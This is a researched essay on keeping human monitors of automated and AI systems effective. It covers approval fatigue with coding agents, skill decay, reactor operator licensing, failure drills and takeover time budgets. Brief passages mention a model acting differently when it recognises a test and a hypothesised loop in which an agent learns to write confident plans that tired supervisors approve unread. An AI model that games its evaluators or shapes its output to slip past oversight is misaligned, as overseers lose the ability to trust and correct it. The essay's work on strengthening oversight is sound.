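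Suppose that a check takes one minute and always finds a fault, and that an undetected fault takes ten hours to repair. If 1 in 100 outputs is faulty, each check saves an average of six minutes of repairs, so checking is worthwhile. If 1 in 1,000 is faulty, each check saves an average of only 36 seconds, less than the minute it takes. A monitor who stops checking at that point misses every fault but has made the right decision. By the same reasoning, some of the testers in Anthropic's experiment may not have been complacent, because a dangerous command in a throwaway environment would have had no consequences for them.

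Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered this objection in a 2008 experiment. Participants controlled a simulated industrial process with help from software that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which information a participant needed to verify each diagnosis, then recorded what participants looked at. Even by this standard, participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

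When faults are rare, monitors also struggle to learn from experience how often to check. A system with a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 correct outputs in a row 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 90% of the time. A monitor who sees such a run therefore has little evidence about which rate is correct, and might overestimate the system's reliability. If an undetected fault would do serious damage, the difference between the two rates could decide whether she should check.

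Moray and Inagaki's objection is a good reason not to treat every miss as a personal failing, but it doesn't justify the arrangement in Tempe. Vasquez was supervising an experimental system that its developer expected to fail, and at 44 mph the car covered almost 100 metres in the five seconds she spent looking down. Most of the harm from a missed failure also fell on other people, so a rate of checking that is sensible for the monitor may be far too low to protect them.

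### Planted faults and other remedies

Airports deal with rare targets partly by adding artificial ones. Their software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, a method known as threat image projection. The software then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial, whether she flagged it or missed it. She therefore sees threats more often and gets feedback on cases that would otherwise provide none, and there is a record of how many she catches.

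The best evidence that this can work comes from the laboratory. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported several attempts to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Most failed, but interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and participants received full feedback worked. Participants kept catching more targets after targets became rare again.

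It is harder to show that planted threats help screeners find real ones, because nobody can count the weapons they miss. Screeners' monthly scores on planted threats are also noisy. If a screener catches 80% on average and sees 25 in a month, her score could easily range from 64% to 96% by chance.

Companies could do something similar with coding agents, since Anthropic's experiment showed that a planted command can be made harmless whatever the user decides. If a developer approves 100 commands a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, he would see a dangerous one about once every 100 working days. With one planted command a day and immediate feedback, he would see about 100 planted commands for every real danger, and would have a reason to read each request. Anthropic's study did not test whether such feedback improves detection. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found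 more silent defects after they had seen their earlier results, which is promising, though they had also had more practice.

Planting faults has drawbacks. A developer who becomes more suspicious will also reject more safe commands. They might learn to recognise the planted faults, or dismiss a real danger as another test. Testers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of, so a developer could catch every planted fault and still miss a new kind.

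Another remedy is to hand the task back to the monitor from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that experiments have established that this reduces complacency, and its computer model of human performance reproduces the effect. For example, an operator in a test car could drive part of each lap, and a developer could write some of the code he would normally leave to an agent.

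After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. This probably does little against the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth observed within half an hour. Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes when the crash happened. Uber's other changes were better suited to the problem. The company put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and her supervisor when she looks away from the road for several seconds.

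Such a camera would probably have caught Vasquez looking away long before the crash, but it can't detect whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Adding a second person doesn't fully solve the problem either. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that instructions do not prevent it.

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for permission less often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 900 are only to read files and one is dangerous. If the software allows those 900 automatically, the user has only 100 to review, and the dangerous request is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. This works only if the automatically approved requests are safe, because nobody will look at them. Claude Code already lets agents read files without asking, and its users still approve 97% of the remaining requests.

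## How monitors lose the skill to intervene

A monitor who notices a fault in time still has to deal with it, and that may mean doing something she has not done for years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself makes this likely. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies to anyone who supervises a machine that does most of the work.

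### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it cannot handle a situation.

An operator's skills deteriorate when she only monitors a plant, because she no longer uses them. A practised operator changes the plant's output with a few adjustments, and it moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only monitored a plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. She may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own clumsy correction. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

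The work that automation leaves to operators is harder than average. An operator usually takes over because something is wrong, so routine actions may not work. She therefore needs more skill than someone who runs the plant by hand every day, but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most operator training.

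The argument is strongest where the monitor can't simply switch the machine off. Bainbridge accepted that a process should shut itself down if this is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't do that in flight, and an AI agent can't safely stop halfway through moving a customer database. The claim that only hard cases remain for the monitor is less certain for AI than for a chemical plant, because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. In Tempe, the person monitoring the car needed to brake for a pedestrian, which any driver can do.

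### Losing track, losing a skill and never having it

Engineers use the term *out-of-the-loop problem* for the poor performance of people who suddenly have to take over from automation. They perform poorly partly because they lack situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, when an agent has worked alone for three hours, even a good programmer needs time to find out what it has changed.

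The other part is *skill decay*, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, which half an hour of reading will not reverse.

A person may also lack a skill because she never learned it. Suppose two radiologists miss a thin bleed while their AI tool is out of order. The older one found such bleeds easily ten years ago but has relied on the tool since then. The younger one trained with the tool and never learned to find them without it. The older radiologist can probably recover the skill with practice, because people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. The younger one needs a teacher, and her problem is harder to discover because the hospital has no earlier results to compare with her current ones.

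### What pilots forget

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had stopped using a trained skill. The loss grew with time, and after more than a year the average score was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of newly trained people. People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones.

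Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found a similar difference in a 1971 experiment, in which they trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

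The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. But when the pilots flew towards the airport without either, they strayed significantly from only one of 48 assigned courses.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

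The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check further or act in time. When an altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

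Casner and colleagues did not know how well these pilots had navigated before they relied on automation. Navigating by radio may be harder than holding a course by hand, so the results don't prove that one skill had decayed more than the other. But all 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in radio navigation, and none still practised it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This may mean that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep the skill, or only that inattentive people make more mistakes.

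Most people who monitor AI systems have no manual controls to operate, and their work depends almost entirely on the mental skills that seem to fade fastest.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of the most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The same doctors worked both with and without the tool, depending on the date.

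*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after an AI tool was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

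This was an observational study, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods differed slightly, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have done worse because they were busier. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, so one unusual clinic probably does not explain it, but a general rise in workload still could. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, 0.06 in both periods.

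Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of almost 28 years. They may still have been able to find adenomas but searched less carefully because they were used to the tool's marks.

A Norwegian trial offers some support for this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because those who found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last period. The trial can't exclude a moderate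 loss of skill, since its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. If so, the doctors had not lost a skill. But a radiologist who uses an AI tool every day could still do worse on the morning it breaks down, before the effect has worn off.

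### Programmers who learn with AI

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI users were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

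How the programmers used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Four who let it do all the work finished fastest, in an average of 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Two who let it write the code but questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

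A coding agent leaves the user even less to do than an assistant that answers questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, those who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as everyone else's but understood less of it.

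Both experiments tested people immediately after a short session, so they don't show what happens over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest records of AI use contain no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. There is also some evidence in the other direction, from a study of only six doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who had learned without it.

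### What engineers told Anthropic

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. Several described something close to Bainbridge's problem. One explained that people who track down a difficult bug themselves read a lot of unrelated code and so learn how the whole system works, but they learn less when Claude takes them straight to the problem. Another worried more about being unable to oversee Claude safely than about being unable to do the work alone. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

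Other engineers were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but said, "I just don't need them anymore", and expected to be able to regain them if necessary. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more willing to take part.

In a more recent survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they programmed with AI, they found and fixed bugs about as often as before, but read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was for. They seem to be getting less practice at the slow investigation that teaches people how a program works.

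### Whether monitors still need the old skills

The engineers who are unconcerned about losing this skill have a serious argument. Programmers once had to manage a computer's memory by hand, and many now don't know how because programming languages do it for them. If agents take over coding, a monitor may only need to know what users want, how to instruct an agent and how to test the result.

Monitors can do without some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because a programmer who forgets the exact syntax can easily look it up or ask an AI system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes asking whether the person in charge could still do the job without the AI. This test is too strict, because a developer who could not write a sorting program from memory can still check that a list is in alphabetical order.

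The comparison with programming languages is imperfect, however. The software that translates a programming language into machine instructions follows exact rules and fails so rarely that most programmers never need to check its output. But an instruction in English can mean several things, and someone has to notice when an agent acts on the wrong one. In the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill seemed to help people fix silent defects, while experience with AI agents did not. If monitoring mainly required new skills, the people who had used agents the most should have done better.

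A developer could also ask a second agent to look for defects, and it may well find more than he would. He would then need his own skills less often. But if the agents disagree about whether the code has a serious error, he has to decide which to believe or find a test that will settle it.

To judge an agent's work, a monitor needs to know what a correct result looks like and which test would expose a wrong one. One security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem. A monitor also needs the habit of checking a suspicious reading against an independent source. Five of the pilots Casner studied failed to do this with their altimeters.

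The skill a monitor needs depends on the intervention. Anyone can press a key to stop an agent, but repairing a database that the agent has left half-converted requires working out what state the database is in, what caused the damage and in what order to undo it. A monitor who can't do this can call an expert, but Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who hasn't been practising either will have the same problem.

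### Where future monitors come from

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Companies that use AI agents are in a similar position. One senior engineer at Anthropic had learned to recognize a good answer through years of programming "the hard way", and thought someone starting now would have to make a deliberate effort to learn as much. Another was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but believed they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

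Routine work has traditionally helped pay for this learning. A junior developer who fixes simple bugs is useful to the company while she becomes a better programmer. If an agent can fix the bugs more cheaply, the company has less reason to hire her. It may hope to recruit experienced people from other companies later, but if every company does this, no company trains beginners.

The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 senior developers, five leave each year, and a junior developer takes eight years to replace one of them. If the company stops hiring juniors, it will still have 100 senior developers for the next eight years, because the juniors it already has will replace those who leave. After that, it will lose five a year. If it only then starts hiring juniors again, it will be down to 60 senior developers by the time the first recruits are ready. AI may improve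 so much in the meantime that 60 are more than enough, but the company has to decide whether to keep hiring juniors long before it can know that.

A company that keeps hiring juniors may still struggle to tell which of them are learning. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, strong and weak programmers were hard to tell apart because both handed in good code when they used the agent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, similarly argues that someone who uses AI in place of practice can produce the same work as someone who uses it to practise better. Testing programmers without AI can reveal the difference.

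Medicine is better protected, because doctors must complete years of supervised training before they can practise alone, even if a machine could do some of their work more cheaply. But a trainee radiologist whose AI tool is always switched on could complete that training without learning to find a thin bleed by herself.

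## How monitors keep the skill to intervene

People keep a skill by using it, so an organisation whose monitors rarely intervene must give them practice another way. US nuclear reactor operators are a useful example, because federal rules set out how they qualify, how often they practise and how examiners test them. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to many of these rules.

### What the operators at Three Mile Island had learned

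From the control room, the operators could have stopped the leak through the stuck relief valve simply by closing a second valve in the same pipe. They took more than two hours to do so, and the idea is usually credited to a supervisor who had just arrived.

The operators had plenty of training, but it had given them a misleading mental model. They had learned to judge how much water was in the reactor by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it, and to avoid letting that tank fill up. This usually works. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor lost water. The rising level led them to cut back the emergency cooling. The simulator they had trained on could not show the level rising while the pressure fell, so they had never practised with those readings together.

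The Three Mile Island operators also had little reason to suspect a core meltdown. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a reactor operator from that time recalls learning that one "was not even possible".

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that deficient training had left the staff unprepared. Yet the training had met the standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in its licensing exams. Those exams were evidently a poor measure of whether someone could handle a serious accident.

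There had been warnings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was high, but they found the leak after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote memos asking for clearer instructions, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Most of the investigators named inadequate operator training as one of several causes. The auditors added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

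### How the United States licenses reactor operators

In 1982, Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training. Few plants had their own simulators, and according to a Federal Register (2001) notice, the industry had pointed to problems with the technology. In 1987 the NRC nevertheless made a simulator part of every operating test. The current rules are in *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* of the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

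Before applying for a licence, a trainee has to carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or the rate of its nuclear reaction. She can do this on the plant or on a simulator of it. She then takes a written exam that draws on fourteen topics, including reactor theory, emergency systems, and how the control and safety systems can fail.

She then takes an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and usually a session on the simulator. She has to interpret alarms and instruments, control the plant in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a control-room team. If she fails, she has to wait two months to reapply. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after any further failure.

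The simulator normally reproduces the control room of one specific plant, and operators follow that plant's procedures on it. The plant's owner must keep testing whether the simulator behaves like the plant and correct any differences. If trainees perform their five control actions on it, its model of the reactor core must match the most recent load of fuel.

A licence lasts six years and covers only the plant it was issued for. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each quarter. If she falls short, she has to spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before she can work independently again.

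She also goes through continuous training programmes, each lasting no more than two years. She has to pass a written exam in each programme and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 operations and faults. Operators practise twelve of them every year, including startups, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other fifteen, such as a failed nuclear instrument, every two years. They can practise the dangerous ones on the simulator. A plant can design its own programme instead, if it bases the programme on a systematic analysis of the job and the NRC approves it.

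These rules correct most of the faults in the operators' preparation. Operators must now practise responding to a loss of coolant every year, on a simulator whose errors the owner has to find and fix. They must also keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures.

### Whether the rules work and what they cost

No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be only about a 2% chance of a record this good. The record is reasonable evidence that meltdowns are rarer than that, but it doesn't show how much training contributed. After the 1979 accident, plants also changed their equipment, instruments and emergency procedures. The rules applied to every plant, so researchers have no untrained operators to compare with.

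Simulator studies show more directly what trained crews can do. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators in Halden, Norway, dealt with a simulated burst tube in a steam generator. The crews had trained for a burst tube, but they generally took longer to identify and isolate the leak when another failure hid the usual radiation signals.

The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) estimates that the paperwork takes 171,299 hours a year and costs about $54.3 million. That averages about 1,800 hours, or roughly one full-time job, for each of the 94 organisations that keep these records. The dollar figure uses the NRC's hourly fee of $317, so the plants' actual costs may be quite different.

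Training costs much more than the paperwork. A plant has to buy and maintain a simulator, and employ instructors and enough operators to run the reactor while others train. Crews commonly spend about one week in five or six on training.

The NRC is now trying to make the system cheaper and more flexible. It has already changed how examiners grade operating tests so that grades better reflect how much a mistake matters for safety (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). In September 2026 it proposed more flexible licensing of control-room staff and less routine reporting (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Duke Energy, which runs several plants, had told the NRC that some licence paperwork was unnecessary because inspectors already review operators' performance every two years. Cutting practice could do far more harm than cutting duplicate forms, which would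 probably do little.

### How airline pilots practise

Airline pilots must also have practiced recently. In the United States, they generally need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator, and captains usually have a simulator session or check about every six months. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow.

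The pilots Casner studied had trouble with navigation skills that hand-flying doesn't exercise, so an airline that wants its pilots to keep those skills has to have them practise navigation too.

Pilots who regularly practise for emergencies can also struggle when one comes unexpectedly. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised. When an emergency came as it did in training, the pilots responded well and their responses varied little. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. In training they usually knew which emergency was coming, so they had practised responding to the problem but not recognising it.

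In a 2018 simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots to handle problems controlling an aircraft. Half practised in a predictable order, and half in varied, unpredictable scenarios. The pilots with unpredictable training adapted faster in a surprise test that required them to use the skill in a new way. The groups did not differ significantly in the other tests, and 20 pilots is a small sample. Still, the two experiments suggest that an organisation should vary its drills and keep their content secret.

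### Failure drills for software engineers

Large software companies have engineers on call to repair a service when it fails. If the service rarely fails, they get little practice. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) therefore recommends that teams be small enough for each engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. This serves the same purpose as the reactor operators' minimum shifts, but engineers don't have to meet it to keep a licence.

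Some drills, such as Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", need no equipment. One engineer describes the symptoms of a failure, often a real one from the past, and another says what she would check and do. The first engineer then tells her what she would see. This trains people to diagnose problems, but the drill can only be as realistic as the first engineer's knowledge of the system allows.

Other drills cause real faults. Since 2006, Google has run disaster exercises in which teams disable systems or pretend that an office has become unreachable. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Deliberately causing faults to learn how a system responds is called *chaos engineering*.

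In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the servers it rented to customers. The restarts affected 218 of Netflix's database servers, and 22 failed to come back, but Netflix reported no downtime. This suggests the drills had helped Netflix build software that could survive the loss of a server. It is much weaker evidence of the engineers' skills, because automated tools replaced the missing servers. A company that wants its drills to train people has to include faults that its software can't fix.

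Most of the evidence for these drills comes from companies describing their own successes. A drill can go wrong and affect real customers, so teams usually limit how much of the service it can reach and prepare a way to stop it. Reactor operators practise responding to a loss of coolant on a simulator because no plant could stage a real one.

### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, collects proposals for helping people supervise agents. Some are features for developers to build, and others are rules for the organisations that use agents. The paper contains no experiments of its own, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

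| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a judgment before seeing the agent's; answer a question before approving | Experiments on AI advice |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone; review related actions together; let software make routine checks | Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer; the rest mostly proposals |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times; plant known errors | Experiments on planted targets in visual search |
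| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice at judging AI output | Experiments on pilots |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks; rotation between tasks; shared shifts | Experiments on radar watch and older automation |
| Role design | Choose experts; separate overseers from people who benefit from approval; drop targets for volume | Mostly proposals |

Some of the most relevant evidence is about strategic friction. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI system. Some participants had to either make a decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice and an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Each decision was short and self-contained, so the result may not apply to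 a developer who approves hundreds of related actions.

Two of the proposals are new and have no direct evidence to support them yet. One is to track whether a supervisor asks for more information when the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's style changes as its supervisor tires, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim.

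The second proposal responds to a possible feedback loop. Suppose a company trains its agent partly on which plans users approve. Tired users approve short, confident plans without reading them closely, so the agent learns to write more of them, which makes careless approval even easier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi infer this risk from how companies train models and do not claim that researchers have observed it in people who supervise agents.

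They also acknowledge that monitoring the supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The measure can then become unreliable, because a developer who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave each request open for a minute while she reads her email.

According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, one advantage of breaks, rotations, planted errors and audits is that they don't depend on the supervisor's judgment in the moment. A tired person is a poor judge of whether she needs a break, so it is better to schedule one in advance. Similarly, under the reactor rules, an operator who has worked too few shifts must go back under supervision even if she feels ready.

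### What carries over to AI

The reactor rules rely on the physics of a reactor staying the same and on engineers knowing many of the ways a plant can fail. An operator can therefore use what she learned ten years ago, and the NRC can list 27 things to practise. A company using AI agents can't rely on either condition. Its supplier may replace a model within months, and the new version may fail in different ways. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

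An agent is easier to simulate than a reactor in one respect, because a company can run the actual model in a copy of its software, while a reactor simulator only imitates the reactor. Copying the software accurately is harder, because the copy may lack the traffic, old data or forgotten program that would turn a small mistake into an outage. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. And an agent may not repeat a dangerous mistake it made before, so the people running a drill may have to script it.

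Practice with the systems around the agent carries over best. A developer needs to know how to cut off an agent's access, find out what it has changed and restore a database, whichever model the agent uses. These skills change only when the company's own systems change. But her knowledge of how the agent behaves needs checking after every update, so a two-year cycle would be far too slow.

Some of what developers have learned about their agents may also be wrong. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Like the pressuriser level at Three Mile Island, these shortcuts are usually reliable but can mislead. A good drill would include an agent that departs from a sensible plan, or one whose code passes every test but still damages customers' data.

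Organisations also have to choose which skills to keep. Addy Osmani's *Skill Atrophy* advises developers to maintain the skills that matter and leave to AI the work where human effort adds least. This is sensible advice, but it is one engineer's opinion, and it doesn't settle which skills matter. A monitor could reasonably start with the interventions she might have to make and what she would need to know to make them.

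### A training year for someone who supervises an agent

The following schedule is illustrative, and no study has tested its hours. Suppose Maya is one of six developers who supervise an agent with access to their company's production systems, the live systems that customers use. She works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, or 1,840 hours. The supplier updates the agent's model four times a year.

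| Activity | Schedule | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Work without the agent | 2 hours a week | 92 |
| Individual drills | 3 hours a month | 36 |
| Unannounced team drills | 4 hours, twice a year | 8 |
| Retraining after model updates | 6 hours, four times a year | 24 |
| Tracing what the agent can reach | 2 hours a quarter | 8 |
| Annual test | 1 day | 8 |
| **Total** | | **176** |

The total is a little under 10% of Maya's working time, and more than half of that is ordinary work the company needs anyway. She spends those hours finding and repairing faults in the live systems by herself rather than writing routine code, because that is what she would have to do if the agent left the systems broken.

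In one of the monthly drills, the agent is converting a copy of the customer database when it starts writing blank addresses. Maya has to notice this and decide whether to stop the agent at once or let it finish the current batch. She then has to take away its access and restore the lost records. A colleague times each step. In some drills nothing is wrong, so she can't pass by stopping the agent every time.

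Real failures would not give Maya enough practice. If the agent causes two serious incidents a year and the six developers take turns handling them, she handles one every three years. In the same period she does 36 individual drills. If each drill takes a colleague 16 hours to prepare, the company spends another 192 hours a year on preparation, or 32 hours per developer.

After a model update, Maya spends an hour reading the supplier's notes and the team's list of known failures. Before each of 20 standard tasks, she writes down what she expects the new version to do, then watches it attempt the task in a copy of the production systems. If she was right about 17 tasks with the old version but only 11 with the new one, her mental model is probably out of date. The company keeps the new version off the live systems until she and the other supervisors can predict its behavior better. She spends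 the last hour updating the list of failures.

This retraining will miss most rare failures. If the new version makes a certain mistake in 1% of tasks, the mistake has only about an 18% chance of appearing in 20 tasks. The company therefore also limits what a new version can change for its first few weeks. If the supplier released an update every month, the retraining would take 72 hours instead of 24, and Maya's total would rise to about 12% of her time. The company might then skip some updates.

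If Maya fails the annual test, she can't approve changes to the live systems until she has trained further and passed. The same applies when she returns from three months' leave, but she first works beside another supervisor for two days. These rules only work if the company has enough supervisors to cover for her, which is one reason reactor operators' training is expensive.

A company with several hundred supervisors could test whether the hours are worth it by randomly choosing half the supervisors to do the weekly work without the agent. After six months, it would give everyone the same unannounced drill, with a failure nobody has practised. If both groups repaired the damage equally well, the company could use those 92 hours for something else.

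## When the system acts faster than a person can respond

Even a well-trained monitor cannot prevent harm that happens before she can respond. Suppose Maya's agent puts a bad line into the settings file just after the copying program has run, so she has ten minutes before the program copies the line to every server. She takes four minutes to notice the change, three to work out what it will do, one to decide and one to restore the old file, which leaves her one minute to spare. If the program ran every five minutes, the bad line would reach the servers four minutes before she restored the file.

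### The time budget

Maya's ten minutes are her *time budget*, the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Intervention works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

The time available to respond starts when someone could first have detected the problem, even if nobody did. In the Tempe crash, most of that time had passed before the operator looked up.

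An organisation can speed up any of the four steps, or it can allow more time for them. If the copying program ran once an hour, Maya would have up to 60 minutes to complete them.

### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. Researchers have timed many of these handovers, mostly in simulators. They usually define the driver's time budget as the time between the car's request and the moment the car would reach the obstacle or some other limit of its automation.

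*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average times for drivers to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the overall mean as 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, and people generally take longer when they have more time. Drivers with a device in their hands took 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 for those without one. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they met a situation, so experiments that repeat the same emergency make people look quicker than they would be on the road.

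A safe design cannot rely on the average response time, because collisions come from the slowest responses. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a lognormal curve, which has the long tail of slow responses that researchers usually find. About 1 driver in 22 would then take longer than 7 seconds, a common time budget in experiments. Some studies also leave out drivers who never responded.

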